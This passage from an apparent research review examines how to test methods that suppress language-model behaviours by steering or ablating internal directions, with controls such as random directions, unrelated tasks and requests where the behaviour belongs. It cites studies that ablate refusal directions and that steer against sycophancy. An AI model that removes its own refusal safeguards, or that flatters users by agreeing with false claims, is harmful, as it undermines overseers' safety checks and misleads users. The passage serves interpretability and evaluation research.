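Some of the measured suppression was probably damage to the model's output. Each behaviour was detected with simple text patterns, so broken text that lacked the pattern counted as suppression. Rosser reports that the model lost coherence at high strengths of the yes/no atom. When the model stopped asking for missing input, it replied "Okay." to incomplete requests, which is not much more helpful.

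Rosser reports no comparison with random changes to the weights, but editing in the opposite direction provides a partial check. Bulleted lists rose to 94% in one direction and fell to 0% in the other, which general damage can't easily explain. Numbered lists rose by only one point, so for them the check provides no evidence against general damage.

### Suppressing a useful habit

Damage is even harder to identify when the suppressed behaviour helps the model. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a feature in an 8B reasoning model that makes the model check a conclusion by a different method or on specific cases. They subtracted this feature at every token while the model worked on AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

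The model verified its work 9 times per response instead of 13, and its responses shortened from 14,000 tokens to 12,000. Verifications fell by about 30% per response, but by only about 19% per thousand tokens. The shorter responses may partly explain the drop in verifications, or they may be a result of it.

Accuracy fell from 0.4667 to 0.4333, which matches a drop from 14 to 13 correct answers out of 30. Fang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. They don't say how many times they ran it, and they don't compare the feature with a random one. Even a larger loss wouldn't prove that steering had damaged the model, because a model that checks its work less should make more mistakes.

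The results for this feature don't suggest that suppression is easier than elicitation either. In the main experiments, adding the feature made the model's verification more explicit or frequent in 76% of cases on AIME problems. Suppression cut verification by less than a third, which isn't clearly a stronger effect, though the two measures aren't directly comparable.

### Random directions of equal size

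Removing a direction can be much more precise than these results suggest. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) examines why Llama 3.3 70B sometimes asks a clarifying question instead of answering a request that involves conflicting values. The researchers computed a difference in means from half of their 100 requests and ablated it on the other half, then swapped the halves. They also ablated a random direction.

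| Test requests | No ablation | Fitted direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 | 21 clarifying questions | 9 | 19 |
| Other 50 | 23 clarifying questions | 5 | 23 |

The random ablation changed the text of 42 and 44 of the 50 answers but had almost no effect on how often the model asked for clarification. Steering by addition could also both lower and raise that rate. On the first test set, it moved the rate from 40% to 0% at one extreme and 86% at the other, and the answers stayed fluent throughout.

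The random control is weaker than it looks, however, because ablating a random direction probably removes less of the activation than ablating the fitted one. The two directions have the same length, but ablation depends only on the activation's component along them. This model's activations have 8,192 dimensions, so the component along a random direction is typically about 1/√8,192, or 1.1%, of the activation's length. At the layer that supplied the direction, a typical activation has a length of 12.1, so a random ablation there removes only about 0.13. A fairer control would change the activation at each token by the same amount as the real ablation, but in a random direction.

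The same point applies to the earlier finding that ablating random directions usually leaves refusal intact. It may also help explain why random features did so much damage in the capital swaps, where Birardi and Paulo edited many features at once and amplified some by 20.

Matching the size of the change is easier for addition, because adding any two vectors of the same length changes the activation by the same amount. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) compares interventions of similar size along random directions and along a direction that controls whether the model declines to answer. Only the interventions along the abstention direction had a clear, systematic effect, although the random control used a single run.

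### Unrelated tasks

Comparison with a random direction shows whether an effect depends on the chosen concept, but even the right direction can damage other abilities. Refusal ablation usually had small side effects, while the strongest elicitation vectors ruined performance on arithmetic. A suppression method therefore also needs testing on tasks unrelated to the concept, and the choice of tasks can affect how much damage is found.

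*Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) ablated refusal directions at the last layer of eight models. On Gemma-2-9B, ablating the standard direction made the text collapse into repetition on half of the test prompts. One automatic judge rated 1.7% of the 120 collapsed answers harmful, while another rated 98.3% of them harmful. Depending on the judge, the same damage could therefore look like an almost complete failure to suppress refusal or a near-perfect success.

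A simple program can catch this kind of damage because repetitive text compresses well. Dang and Ngo marked an answer as collapsed if it was at least 200 bytes long and standard compression software could shrink it to less than a fifth of its size. They traced the collapse to overlap between the refusal direction and the average activation on ordinary requests, which made the ablation affect ordinary text too. Removing the overlap cut collapse from 50% to 1%, while the share of fluent answers that counted as successful stayed at about 14%, so the collapse had contributed nothing useful to the suppression.

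Multiple-choice tests can miss large changes in what a model writes. No intervention in this study changed MMLU accuracy by more than 0.7 points, yet the standard ablation substantially changed 88% of Gemma-2-2B's answers to ordinary requests. A multiple-choice answer depends only on which of four letters has the highest score, so it can stay the same even when most of the model's prose changes.

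A rewritten answer isn't necessarily worse, and a judge that compared answers before and after steering usually showed little overall preference. But a test unrelated to the concept should include some free writing, and preferably multi-step problems such as arithmetic word problems.

### Requests where the concept belongs

A steering vector can pass both of these controls and still suppress too much. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) tested for this on Llama-3-8B. Tests of a vector against sycophancy usually have users make false or one-sided statements and measure whether the model agrees less often. Buchan also had users say the opposite, so that one user claimed the Earth was flat and another claimed it was round.

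The vector was a difference in means between disagreement and agreement. On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, such as whether cats or dogs are better, its agreement rate started at 93% and fell by 89%. On well-established facts, such as the Earth being round, its agreement with true statements started at 96% and fell by 14%. The vector mostly reduced sycophancy, but it also reduced correct agreement. Testing only the false statements would not have revealed this damage, because the model rejected nearly all of them before steering.

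The real vector produced a gap of 75 percentage points between the two kinds of agreement, while a random direction, tested on some of the items, produced a gap of only 7. The selectivity therefore came from the vector's direction. But at twice the main strength, fewer than 68% of responses were valid.

The prompt mattered more than the vector. In the main test, the user's message told the model to act like a friend in a casual conversation. With neutral wording and no steering, agreement on the sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5%, while the model still agreed with every true statement. Adding the vector at half strength then lowered agreement with true statements to 70%. However, a developer can't always control how users phrase their messages.

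More carefully chosen vectors may be more selective. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) computed separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. The two kinds of agreement had nearly the same direction in the early layers of Qwen3-30B but clearly different ones in the middle layers. Buchan steered at layer 8 with a vector that combined both kinds, which may be why the steering affected both.

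Vennemeyer and colleagues subtracted the genuine-agreement vector on Qwen3-30B, which changed genuine agreement by 8.7 percentage points on average across layers and the other behaviours by at most 0.4. But sycophantic agreement started near zero, so it could hardly fall. When genuine agreement is suppressed, the model also stops giving the right answer when a user correctly says that 18 − 12 = 6. A damaged model could also get this wrong without becoming more sycophantic or flattering. The paper provides good evidence that the behaviours have separate directions, but this test doesn't rule out that the subtraction damaged the model.

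Written bans need similar controls. An unrelated ban, such as the instruction not to mention flowers in the white-bear study by Ramnauth and Scassellati, serves the same purpose as the random direction. Requests about the banned subject test whether the ban is too broad. A written ban can state exceptions in a few words, as OpenAI's goblin instruction did. A fixed steering vector has no way to include them, so one that keeps goblins out of a coding session would also act on a request for a story about goblins.
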